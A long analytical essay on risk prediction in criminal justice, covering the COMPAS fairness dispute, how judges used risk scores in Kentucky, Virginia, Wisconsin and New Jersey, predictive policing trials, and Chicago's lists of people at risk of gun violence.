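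Harcourt replied in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2008). According to Sapir, he agreed that the criticisms could apply to clinical judgment too, but said he had concentrated on statistics to answer the strongest case for prediction. He also defended his suggestion that prediction might be acceptable for terrorists, serial killers and child molesters, arguing that the ratchet is a harm to weigh against the benefits of prediction, which are greater when it prevents such crimes. Sapir found this only partly convincing. Harcourt's complaint that prediction distorts just punishment doesn't depend on that weighing, and governments have declared war on many crimes they considered heinous, including drug trafficking.

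### Two kinds of fairness

The argument over race became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white people. Among those whom police did rearrest, it had rated 28% of Black people as low risk, compared with 48% of white people.

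According to Humerick's *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020), the company replied that the tool predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race. A given rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for a Black defendant as for a white one, a property called calibration. Matias Barenstein later found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders in its data. That error inflated the rearrest rate but didn't affect the comparison between Black and white defendants whom police did not rearrest.

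Both sides were largely right about the numbers. Suppose police will rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 30 of the 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. A flag therefore indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

| | Group with 50 rearrests | Group with 30 rearrests |
|---|---|---|
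| Correct flags | 30 | 18 |
| False alarms | 20 | 12 |
| People police will not rearrest | 50 | 70 |
| Share of these people wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

The tool treats both groups alike by two reasonable standards, yet a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a flag. The general formula, where p is the base rate and PPV the positive predictive value, is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of reoffenders flagged

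If the last two terms are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are also equal or the tool never raises a false alarm. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no calibrated tool can have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups.

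Even with a better-designed tool, a court must therefore accept some inequality, though it can choose which. The theorem doesn't establish which choice is right, and it takes the base rates as given. If police rearrest one group more often partly because they watch it more closely, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to rearrest and still exaggerate that group's offending.

### An unequal past

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson argued that all prediction has this problem, whether or not it involves an algorithm, because it uses the past to guess the future. If the past was racially unequal, the predictions will be too. Removing race from the data does little, because other facts in the data correlate with race. Going back to a judge's intuition doesn't help either, because the judge learned from the same past. Mayson thought it would be better for the state to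 change how it responds to risk and offer high-risk people support instead of confining them.

Mayson's argument applies even when the records are accurate. If poverty and bad schools have made people in one district more likely to commit robbery, an accurate count of robberies will show that difference and a good forecast will reproduce it. Correcting for patrol hours would not remove the difference, because uneven patrolling did not cause it.

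Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that statistical tools make the inequality worse. Among people in the COMPAS data with similar recorded histories, they found that Black people had risk scores 12% to 19% higher than others. They then trained a standard statistical model on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to count as high risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They explain that a model trained for accuracy will use any trait that predicts the outcome, including traits that are common among Black people because of past policing.

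They next adjusted the model until it rated about the same share of each group as high risk, a standard called demographic parity. Its measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for others. They argue that much of this loss is illusory because accuracy was measured against biased arrest data. If police arrest some people more readily than others, a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

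They are right about the measure, and there is another reason to distrust the 31%. The study defined its outcome by COMPAS scores and needed a second dataset to find out who had been rearrested, so the figure seems to measure how far the fairer model departs from COMPAS. But this doesn't show that the fairer model predicts crime better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable data exist only on arrests, not on who commits crimes. That is too sweeping, since surveys of victims and records of violent deaths provide some evidence that doesn't depend on patrols. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether demographic parity harms the public.

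### Better data and new loops

The more an AI system learned from arrest records, the more its predictions would reflect where the police had been. This feedback loop weakens when forecasts use evidence that the police did not choose to collect, such as hospital records of stab wounds, insurance claims and victim surveys. AI could make these sources much easier to combine. Location data from patrol cars could show how long officers spend on each street, which is needed to correct for patrol time. A department could also send some patrols to randomly chosen places, so that part of its data came from a fair sample. Harcourt favours replacing profiling with random searches.

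Greater accuracy would partly relieve the conflict over error rates. If the tool in the table flagged 90% of reoffenders and 90% of its flags were right, it would wrongly flag 10% of harmless people in the first group instead of 40%, and 4% in the second instead of 17%. But harmless people in the first group would still be 2.3 times as likely to be flagged, because that ratio depends only on the base rates.

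A stronger model would help less with deterrence. Records of past searches can't show how many drivers carried drugs undetected, so the police would have to deliberately vary the number of searches and measure offending another way.

AI could also create feedback loops around individuals. Suppose two people on probation break a minor rule equally often, but software checks the one with the higher score every day and the other once a week. It will record about seven times as many violations for the first person, and if violations raise the score, his higher score will seem justified. A probation officer has time for only so many checks, whereas software can make them almost without limit. Cameras remove a similar limit on policing places. A city with a fixed number of officers can add patrols in A only by taking them from B, but it can keep adding cameras in A and then cite the extra recorded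 crime as a reason to install more.

A feedback loop could be harder to detect in written records than in numbers. An officer who sees that a man has been scored "high risk" may describe him as evasive after an ordinary conversation. A language model that later processes the report may treat "evasive" as new evidence, even though the word partly reflects the earlier score. Agencies could reduce this problem by recording whether officers saw a score before writing their reports, or by hiding scores from report writers.

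A state could avoid some of these feedback loops by watching everyone equally, but that would put the whole population under surveillance. Officials would also have to investigate alerts at the same rate everywhere, because most alerts would become crime records only if someone investigated them.

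## What judges and officers do with a score

A mistaken risk score harms nobody until an official acts on it. An accurate one does no good if the official ignores it or would have made the same decision anyway. A tool's influence is therefore the product of two numbers:

share of decisions changed = share where the advice differs from what the official would have done × share of those where the official follows it

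If a judge would have disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases and follows it in 40% of those, the tool changes 12% of her decisions. Some of these changes may offset each other. If she jails six people she would have released and releases six she would have jailed, the jail population stays the same. The only possible gain is that the six she jails are more dangerous than the six she releases.

States often adopted risk tools with the explicit goal of locking up fewer people, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Reformers hoped the tools would make decisions more consistent and reserve cells for the highest-risk offenders.

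In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would have happened if a machine-learning model had made bail decisions instead of judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant missing a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues treated the model's decisions as final, but in real courts a judge can overrule them.

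### Kentucky's judges drift back

Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. According to The Intercept's (2020) report on her study, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, with a larger rise among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. But judges were soon "going back to their prior ways", as Stevenson put it, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

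Even at first, the number of people leaving jail rose much less than the number excused from paying, presumably because many of them would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. She compares periods before and after the law, so other changes in those years may have affected the figures. Still, she found no sign of the simulated gains, in which either jail numbers or crime could fall without the other rising.

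### Virginia's judges spare the young

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up cells, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and had a risk tool built to choose which ones. Courts across the state began using the tool in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the score was low enough, the judge received a cover sheet with a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

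*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were almost alike except for the tick, so a sudden difference in their sentences would show its effect. People with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges evidently took some notice of the tool, but they still sent more than half of the people with a tick to jail or prison.

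Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing sentences before and after July 2002, using offenders it didn't cover to account for other changes. The tool was meant to free up cells, but nonviolent offenders were no less likely to be locked up than before. Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones, and the two changes offset each other.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this exchange reduced crime, although it should have. Prison did not seem to have made the high scorers more likely to offend later, since people just above the cut-off faced fewer new felony charges than people just below it, even seven years after sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac also built a more complex model to see whether a better tool would have helped, but it sorted offenders only about as well as the state's simple checklist.

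A more convincing explanation is that judges didn't want to lock up young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave people under 23 high scores. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert them than older people with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by about 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed it fully, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and around 50%.

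Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less to blame for what they do and many of them grow out of crime. A judge who spares a high-risk 19-year-old may therefore be aware of the risk. A simulation that measures only crime prevention will count her decision as an error, and so exaggerate how much crime an algorithm could prevent in a court that still values mercy. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if Virginia's judges had strictly followed the algorithm, incarceration would have fallen, as the state wanted, but young people would have received longer sentences.

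Among people with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to use their discretion to divert a Black defendant than a white one with a similar score. Statewide, the racial gap in sentences did not measurably change, though the data could not rule out a rise of about 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the half of courts that seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'.

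### A coin toss in Wisconsin

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of risk scores in real bail hearings (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the results only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return.

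The first year's data covered 1,891 people. Judges saw the printout for one group and not for the other, and they released 705 people in each group on a signed promise, about three-quarters of cases. Over the following year, 27.3% of the people whose judge saw the printout committed a recorded new offence, compared with 28.0% of the others. Missed court dates were about equally common in both groups.

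*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judges' decisions with the recommendations, including those the judges hadn't seen. Judges departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. Showing them the advice therefore removed less than a fifth of the disagreement, a net change of about one decision in eighteen.

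| Recommendation | Judge required cash bail without seeing it | Judge required cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signed promise | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The printout made judges harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others, much as the tick did in Virginia. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

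Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following every PSA recommendation would have been worse than leaving the judges alone. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, so a judge who always followed it would have required bail over 40% more often than judges did unaided. Many of the additional people required to post bail would have caused no trouble if released on a promise to appear in court. Judges were often right to override the tool here, and reformers who wanted fewer people in jail should have welcomed it. The researchers also report that a large language model did worse than the judges, but a result from 2024 is a poor guide to current models.

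Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect of the printout on racial differences, but they found hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

Random assignment makes this the most trustworthy of the studies, but it covers one county and is fairly small. With about 945 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in new offences is roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The same judges also handled cases with and without printouts. If they learned from the printouts what a high-risk defendant looks like and applied this in cases without one, the comparison would understate the tool's effect.

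### New Jersey changed the law too

New Jersey had by far the largest fall in jail numbers. Its reform took effect in January 2017 and introduced the PSA statewide, but it also almost eliminated money bail. To hold someone until trial, a prosecutor now had to ask for detention and persuade a judge at a hearing. The law also set deadlines for bringing detained people to trial.

The state's courts reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Part of the fall came before the law took effect, as police and courts prepared for it. The share of released defendants charged with a serious new crime rose from 12.7% in 2014 to 13.7% in 2017, a small increase given how many fewer people were jailed. The number of Black people in jail also fell sharply, but they made up 54% of the jail population both before and after the reform,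 so the racial imbalance that reformers had hoped to reduce did not change.

Nobody can say how much the PSA contributed, because every New Jersey county got the tool and the new rules at the same time. A comparison with Kentucky suggests the rules mattered more. Kentucky's judges could go back to requiring money bail, and many did. New Jersey had nearly eliminated that option, so a judge who wanted to keep a defendant in jail before trial would have needed a prosecutor's motion and a hearing. The score may still have helped politically, by reassuring legislators that courts could identify dangerous defendants without relying on money bail.

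Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research up to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. The main evidence for a larger effect is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% where officials used risk tools. If half of defendants would otherwise have been locked up, that would reduce the share to 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

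### Why officials override

The tool's influence faded in Virginia, as it had in Kentucky. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of the people the tool rated low-risk in the early years, but only 35% to 40% later. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty made judges pay attention at first, or that judges tried the tool and did not find it useful.

The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the risk assessment tool they used. *Judging Risk*, a study of the state's judges, found that their use of the tool varied widely and that they were divided in their opinions of it. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics". California's parole agents had been similarly attached to their own knowledge of each parolee when managers asked them to sort caseloads by risk.

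Judges could also ignore the tool without explaining why. Virginia's judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines, but a tick on the cover sheet added a lighter sentence to the permitted range without removing the ordinary one.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in a violent case. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although the address was a poor predictor of whether someone would cause trouble. A rule requiring every judge to follow the score would prevent the good overrides along with the bad.

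Fear of blame probably explains some of the caution. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who wouldn't have. Suppose a judge fears the first mistake b times as much as the second. She will hold anyone whose chance of offending, p, is high enough that

p × b > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + b)

A judge who fears a bad release and a needless detention equally will detain people whose risk is above 50%. If she fears a bad release nine times as much, she will detain everyone above 10%. At that lower threshold, she will detain a man whether she guesses his risk is 40% or a tool tells her it is 20%. A tool can be much more accurate than a judge and still change few of her decisions, because most of its corrections don't move a person's estimated risk across her threshold.

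A score can also change how much blame a judge expects. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in 2001 to allow longer sentences for the riskiest. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged. Yet sentences for rape fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores reduced the political risk of leniency, because a judge could point to the official assessment if the offender committed another crime. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. This is only a guess, and the scores may instead have persuaded judges that some of these men were less dangerous than they had thought. If the hypothesis is correct, a high score should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores one leaves a record that could be used to blame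 her.

### When the form comes back blank

An agency can influence a judge even when it gives no advice. Feeley told Zysman and Sicardi that judges in New York took "no recommendation" as a "no", so using models that needed more facts kept more people in jail.

If each fact independently has a 5% chance of being missing, a five-question form will be incomplete for 23% of people and a twenty-question form for 64%. The real increase would be smaller, because a man with no fixed address probably lacks several of the other facts too. Yet he is the kind of person bail reform was meant to help. Feeley was recalling what he saw and did not measure the effect. The PSA largely avoids this problem because it needs no interview.

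AI could fill some of the gaps by finding facts in other records, or by making a prediction without them. Designers may prefer a system that gives no prediction when it is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach, which it calls selective abstention. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their data, so members of those groups would get no prediction more often. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer under British discrimination law to show the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. Feeley's experience adds a practical reason to agree. A judge who fears blame may take a missing prediction as a bad sign, although a warning could easily have the same effect.

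### When AI also writes the reasons

Laws and policies in Britain and elsewhere rely on human involvement as a main safeguard when officials use AI. The court studies seem reassuring, since judges often overrode the tools and, in Virginia, did so more often over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence so far that judges rely on them too much. But Sargeant and colleagues cite many studies from various settings in which people accepted a model's advice even when it was wrong. When the model also explained its advice, people were more willing to accept it, whether or not it was correct.

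The difference may come from what the tools provided. Judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County got a score, a tick or a one-line recommendation, none of which did their writing for them. An AI system that drafts a full set of reasons makes it much easier to agree than to disagree, because an official who disagrees can't just sign the draft and has to write her own reasons and explain why the draft is wrong.

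Sentencing in Virginia gives a hint of how much this effort matters. Judges there had to give written reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines, and they stayed within them about 80% of the time. They followed the tick, which they could ignore without explanation, less than half the time. The comparison is rough, because the guidelines gave judges a range of sentences, while following the tick meant imposing a sentence quite different from the usual one. Still, it suggests that officials will follow an AI system's drafts far more often than they followed the old scores.

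In Dane County, showing judges the PSA's advice removed about 19% of their disagreements with it. If ready-written reasons had raised that to 80%, the tool would have changed about 24% of decisions instead of 5.6%. If a system were better than the judge at everything the decision involves, this would be good, and the simulated benefits would be more achievable. But with the PSA, it would have led to many more unnecessary demands for cash bail. Officials would override the system less often while its mistakes affected more people.

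Because officials fear blame, AI-written reasons are likely to increase detention more than release, unless the law makes detention harder, as New Jersey's did. If an official releases a man despite a well-argued three-page case for detention, and he kills someone, journalists and lawyers will quote those pages. If she detains him and he was harmless, nobody will find out. A written case for release would give her some protection, but she would still be responsible for releasing him.

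If the system will write good reasons for whatever an official has already decided, overriding its advice becomes easy again, and a judge could show mercy to a 19-year-old without extra work. But those reasons would reveal little about why the official made that decision. A judge who is less willing to spare Black defendants could get a sensible-looking explanation in every case, and an appeal court reading the explanations one at a time would have trouble noticing the pattern.

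How often officials agree with an AI system does not by itself show that human review works, though agencies will be tempted to use it that way. A 98% agreement rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading its drafts. Dane County's researchers could tell how much the advice mattered only because they knew what judges did without it. An agency could make the same comparison by withholding the AI's recommendation in a random sample of cases, or by having officials record a provisional decision before they see the draft. Both methods take staff time, which agencies buy such systems partly to save.

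## What happens to people flagged as high risk

Suppose the police have a list of 100 people, 17 of whom will become shooting victims in the next 18 months. Officers visit everyone on the list, and the visits make no difference. With a perfect forecast they would have had to visit only 17 people, but all 17 would still have become victims. The number of harms prevented is

people flagged × share of flags that are right × share of those harms that the response prevents

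A better forecast achieves nothing if the action taken in response has no effect. Jail at least keeps a burglar off the street for a while, but police who act on forecasts outside the courts usually have weaker options, such as driving around a block or knocking on a door.

### A better map with the same patrols

PredPol, patrol software based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, had its best-known test in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial, which ran for 510 days across three police divisions. For each shift, an algorithm and a police analyst each mapped twenty squares, 150 metres on a side, where they expected burglaries and car crime. A random draw each day decided which map officers received. Both kinds of map had the same format, and officers didn't know there were two.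 Commanders told officers to "get in the box" when they had time and let them choose their tactics.

The algorithm predicted where crime would happen more accurately than the analysts did. On days assigned to the algorithm, 4.2% of crimes happened inside the squares it chose, compared with 2.2% inside the analysts' squares on the days assigned to them. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm's squares reduced crime by 7.4%, and found no significant effect for patrols using the analysts' squares.

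The 7.4% does not compare the algorithm with the analysts. It comes from a regression on patrol time:

crimes in a day = division's usual number + β × minutes of patrol in the squares

Every 1,000 minutes of patrol meant roughly one crime fewer in the algorithm's squares (β of about −0.00098) and half a crime fewer in the analysts' squares (β of −0.00047). The 7.4% is the estimated effect of an average amount of patrol compared with none. Mohler and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between the two values of β, but their standard errors imply that the difference (0.00051) is smaller than its own standard error (about 0.00067).

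There are other reasons to doubt the estimate. Officers went to the squares when they weren't answering calls, so a day with many burglaries left them less time to patrol. The regression would then show less crime on days with more patrol even if the patrols deterred nobody. The effect also looks too big. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crime fell inside the algorithm's squares when officers weren't using them and 3.9% when they were. For patrols to cut crime across a whole division by 7.4%, most of the crime they prevented would have to have been outside the squares. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours, which is plausible, but this would have to prevent a lot of crime elsewhere to explain the estimate.

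Days were assigned at random to the algorithm or the analyst, so their crime totals can be compared directly. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 days when officers had the algorithm's squares and 347 on the 62 days when they had the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. Total crime hardly differed in either place, even though the algorithm's squares had captured about twice as large a share of crime as the analyst's. With so few days, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three more were on its board of advisers, so these raw counts deserve more weight than the projected savings of $17 million a year.

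### The same map with different patrols

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested several kinds of patrol with one forecasting program, HunchLab. It randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. Every day, HunchLab marked three squares in each district, each about the size of a city block, for one eight-hour shift. One group of districts told officers about the squares at roll call and asked them to pay attention when they could. Another added a marked car that did little except patrol the squares, and a third used plain-clothes officers in an unmarked car. The control districts never saw the forecasts.

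The property crime phase lasted three months in the summer of 2015, and a violent crime phase followed that winter. These are the differences from the control districts in and immediately around the squares:

| Response | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder at roll call | 11% more | 56% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 4% more |
| Marked car | 31% less | 24% more |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The marked car's effect on property crime could plausibly be anywhere from a 73% decrease to a 78% increase. The violent crime figures mean very little, since the five control districts together had only 24 violent crimes in the relevant areas.

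Even if the 31% reduction is real, it amounts to few crimes. The control districts averaged about 14 property crimes each in these areas over the 90 days, so a marked car would have prevented about four per district, or one for roughly every 170 hours of patrol. The patrols may have prevented more than that, because property crime also seemed to be lower in the eight hours after the car left.

HunchLab's developers also deliberately made the forecasts a little worse by adding some randomness to the squares, because they had heard from another city that officers found it boring to keep returning to the same place.

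RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) covers six districts in Shreveport, Louisiana. Three received maps that predicted property crime over the next month, and three received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. Commanders were supposed to agree on tactics at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place, so the patrols differed.

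The commander of two of the three districts with predictive maps sent officers out in pairs and excused them from routine calls. These officers stopped people over minor violations, searched those with serious records or outstanding warrants, and questioned neighbours after a crime. In the third district, officers patrolled alone, kept answering calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. They worked about 1,200 hours, compared with about 2,000 in each of the other two.

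During the first four months, property crime in the two districts with paired officers was 35% lower than in their control districts, while the district with lone officers showed no significant change. The monthly hours then dropped by more than 60% and the advantage disappeared. Over the whole trial, RAND found no evidence that the predictive maps reduced crime more than the ordinary ones. The 35% result is only a lead for further research, because it comes from part of a small trial that was singled out afterwards. The tactics behind it also relied on stopping people over trivial matters, and crime figures don't measure the harm of those stops.

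A crude forecast can be enough to reduce crime if the police response is strong. Mohler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Philadelphia that used a weighted count of the previous three years' crimes to choose hot spots. New recruits patrolled them on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23% lower than in the comparison areas. Few departments could afford to sustain such patrols.

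### Chicago's list

A police officer can deter crime on a block by standing there, but it is much less clear what she should do about a person who has a high risk score and hasn't been accused of anything.

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave their district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. According to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the model behind the list estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim from only two counts. The first was how many people arrested with him were later killed, and the second was how many people arrested with those fellow arrestees were later killed. Headquarters then adjusted the list by hand.

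Commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with the people on the list. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to find them at home or elsewhere, ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and five did some of both. Researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's crime meetings, and in 69% of them nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. Saunders and colleagues wondered whether any of this should count as a prevention strategy.

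The manual changes had kept some people with high scores off the list, and Saunders and colleagues used them to build a comparison group. Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues think some officers may have looked through the list for suspects when trying to solve a shooting.

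If those arrests caught the right people, they were worth making and may have prevented further shootings. But police were treating people who were supposed to get protection as leads, and the model's estimate of who was likely to be killed is poor evidence of who fired a gun.

The evidence that the list protected nobody is weaker than it looks. Saunders and colleagues note that even a "very high risk" person might have a 1% chance of becoming a homicide victim in a year. At that rate, about four of the 426 would have been killed without any intervention, and a study of this size could not have detected a fall to two. The comparison of shootings is more informative because shootings are more common. The model was also narrow because it built the list from links to earlier victims. Only 16% of the people killed in Chicago that year had such a link, so the list had little chance of including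 the other 84%.

### Jobs and therapy

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, built a much better model of who in Chicago is likely to be shot. They trained it on police records of arrests and victimisation for almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, nearly 17% became shooting victims within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

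Five out of six of these flags were still wrong, and Heller and colleagues see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using them for law enforcement. They suggest using them to offer social services instead. The most that a city should be willing to spend on each person is

risk of being a victim × share of that risk the service removes × cost of a shooting

A service that halves a 17% risk would prevent about 8.5 shootings for every 100 people served. It is estimated to be worth up to $190,900 per person, which implies that a shooting costs society about $2.2 million. A false alarm wastes some of the money, but it does little harm to a person who gets a job he didn't need for his safety.

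Even halving the risk for all 500 people would prevent only about 42 shootings over 18 months. At Chicago's average rate, about 4,300 people would become victims in that time, so the city's total would fall by about 1%. To prevent more, the city would have to serve many more people, most of them at lower risk.

The estimate also assumes that some service can halve the risk. Heller and Max Kapustin, who also worked on the forecasting study, helped test one candidate, READI Chicago, which offered men 18 months of paid work with cognitive behavioural therapy. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Monica Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reported the results in 2023. An algorithm identified some of the men, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others, and others came to the programme when they left jail or prison. A lottery then decided which men were offered a place.

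The programme made no statistically significant difference to the trial's main measure, an index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell, but chance could explain the fall once the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. Among the men whom outreach workers had referred, however, both arrests for shootings and the risk of becoming a victim fell sharply, and chance was an unlikely explanation. The researchers had planned to analyse this group separately, which makes the result more credible than one found by searching the data afterwards, although it still comes from one group in a trial whose main result was null.

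One possible explanation is that outreach workers could tell which men were ready to accept a job and change how they lived. The algorithm estimated how much danger a man was in, and a man in great danger may have no interest in therapy. The benefits were concentrated among the outreach referrals with high predicted risk, so outreach workers' judgment and the algorithm's predictions may work best together.

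### Watching more closely

A probation or parole agency is more likely to respond to a high score with closer supervision. In the 1980s many American agencies set up intensive programmes with small caseloads, frequent visits and regular drug tests. Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner ran randomised trials of these programmes in several states and published the combined results in 1993. People under intensive supervision were arrested for new crimes about as often as people under ordinary supervision, but officers caught them breaking the rules of supervision much more often, and more of them went to prison as a result.

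Much of this follows from the number of checks. A man with a 5% chance of failing any one drug test has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year if he is tested monthly, and a 93% chance if he is tested weekly.

The closely watched group did not have fewer arrests for new crimes. This weakens an argument that defenders of close supervision can make, that a failed test is an early warning and sending the man back to prison prevents the crime he was about to commit. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because closer watching may also uncover crimes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would hide some real improvement. But an agency that wanted to reduce both crime and imprisonment got, at best, slightly less crime, and it ended up with more people in prison.

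### Help, and who brings it

Mayson argues for responding to risk with support, starting from the difference between risk and blame. Blame concerns what a person freely chose to do, and it can justify punishment. A risk score only estimates what may happen, and a victim of circumstances can score as high as a ruthless criminal. A score is therefore a reason for the state to reduce the danger with as little burden as possible on everyone, including the person scored, but not a reason to make anyone suffer.

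Helping someone find housing, get drug treatment or recover a suspended driving licence restricts them less than an electronic tag does. If being flagged led to this kind of help, it would also matter less that harmless Black defendants are flagged more often than harmless white ones. Mayson accepts that the state still has to restrain some people because they pose such an acute threat to others.

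She is less convincing on whether support works. She points out that very little evidence supports any way of managing an individual's risk, including electronic monitoring, and concludes that support has just as much promise. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to tag people, but it doesn't show that support such as job training works. She also cites an estimate that ten more community organisations per 100,000 residents reduce a city's murder rate by 9%. That is encouraging, but the estimate is for whole cities, not for people a model has flagged.

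Support could also improve the forecasts. A prisoner worried about parole would have less reason to hide a drug problem if admitting it could lead only to treatment.

In a policing strategy called focused deterrence, police warn the people they think most likely to be involved in violence and also offer them services. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, in July 2026, cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most of these programmes reduced violence, often substantially. Mayson warns that in practice "the carrot tends to get lost", partly because police officers are not trained as social workers. The evaluations don't show whether the services contributed to the reduction. Saunders and colleagues note that nearly all the evaluations measured crime in the community but did not follow the people targeted, and that police and residents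 had chosen those people without an algorithm.

In a pilot in one Chicago police district, the commander or a deputy visited people on the Strategic Subject List or their families, together with someone from a non-profit that coordinated services, and told them about the danger they were in. Nobody recorded whether anyone received the services. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived in that district, so we can learn almost nothing about the approach from the results.

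When a police commander offers a family help, the family also learns that the police are watching. *Fighting Pre-Crime* (Spitler, 2026) describes how bad this can get without the help. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used school records and other data to flag a boy who had committed no serious offence. Officers visited his parents' home unannounced, sometimes several times a day, until the family moved away. According to the R Street Institute, former deputies in the county described an order to pressure people until they moved or sued.

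The same school records could have shown a youth worker that the boy was struggling. A city could reduce the danger by letting a service use police records to find people but report nothing back to the police. READI's results for outreach referrals give some reason to think that people outside the police can do this work well. But people will accept help only if they trust the promise of confidentiality, and the police will have an obvious reason to ask for an exception after a murder.

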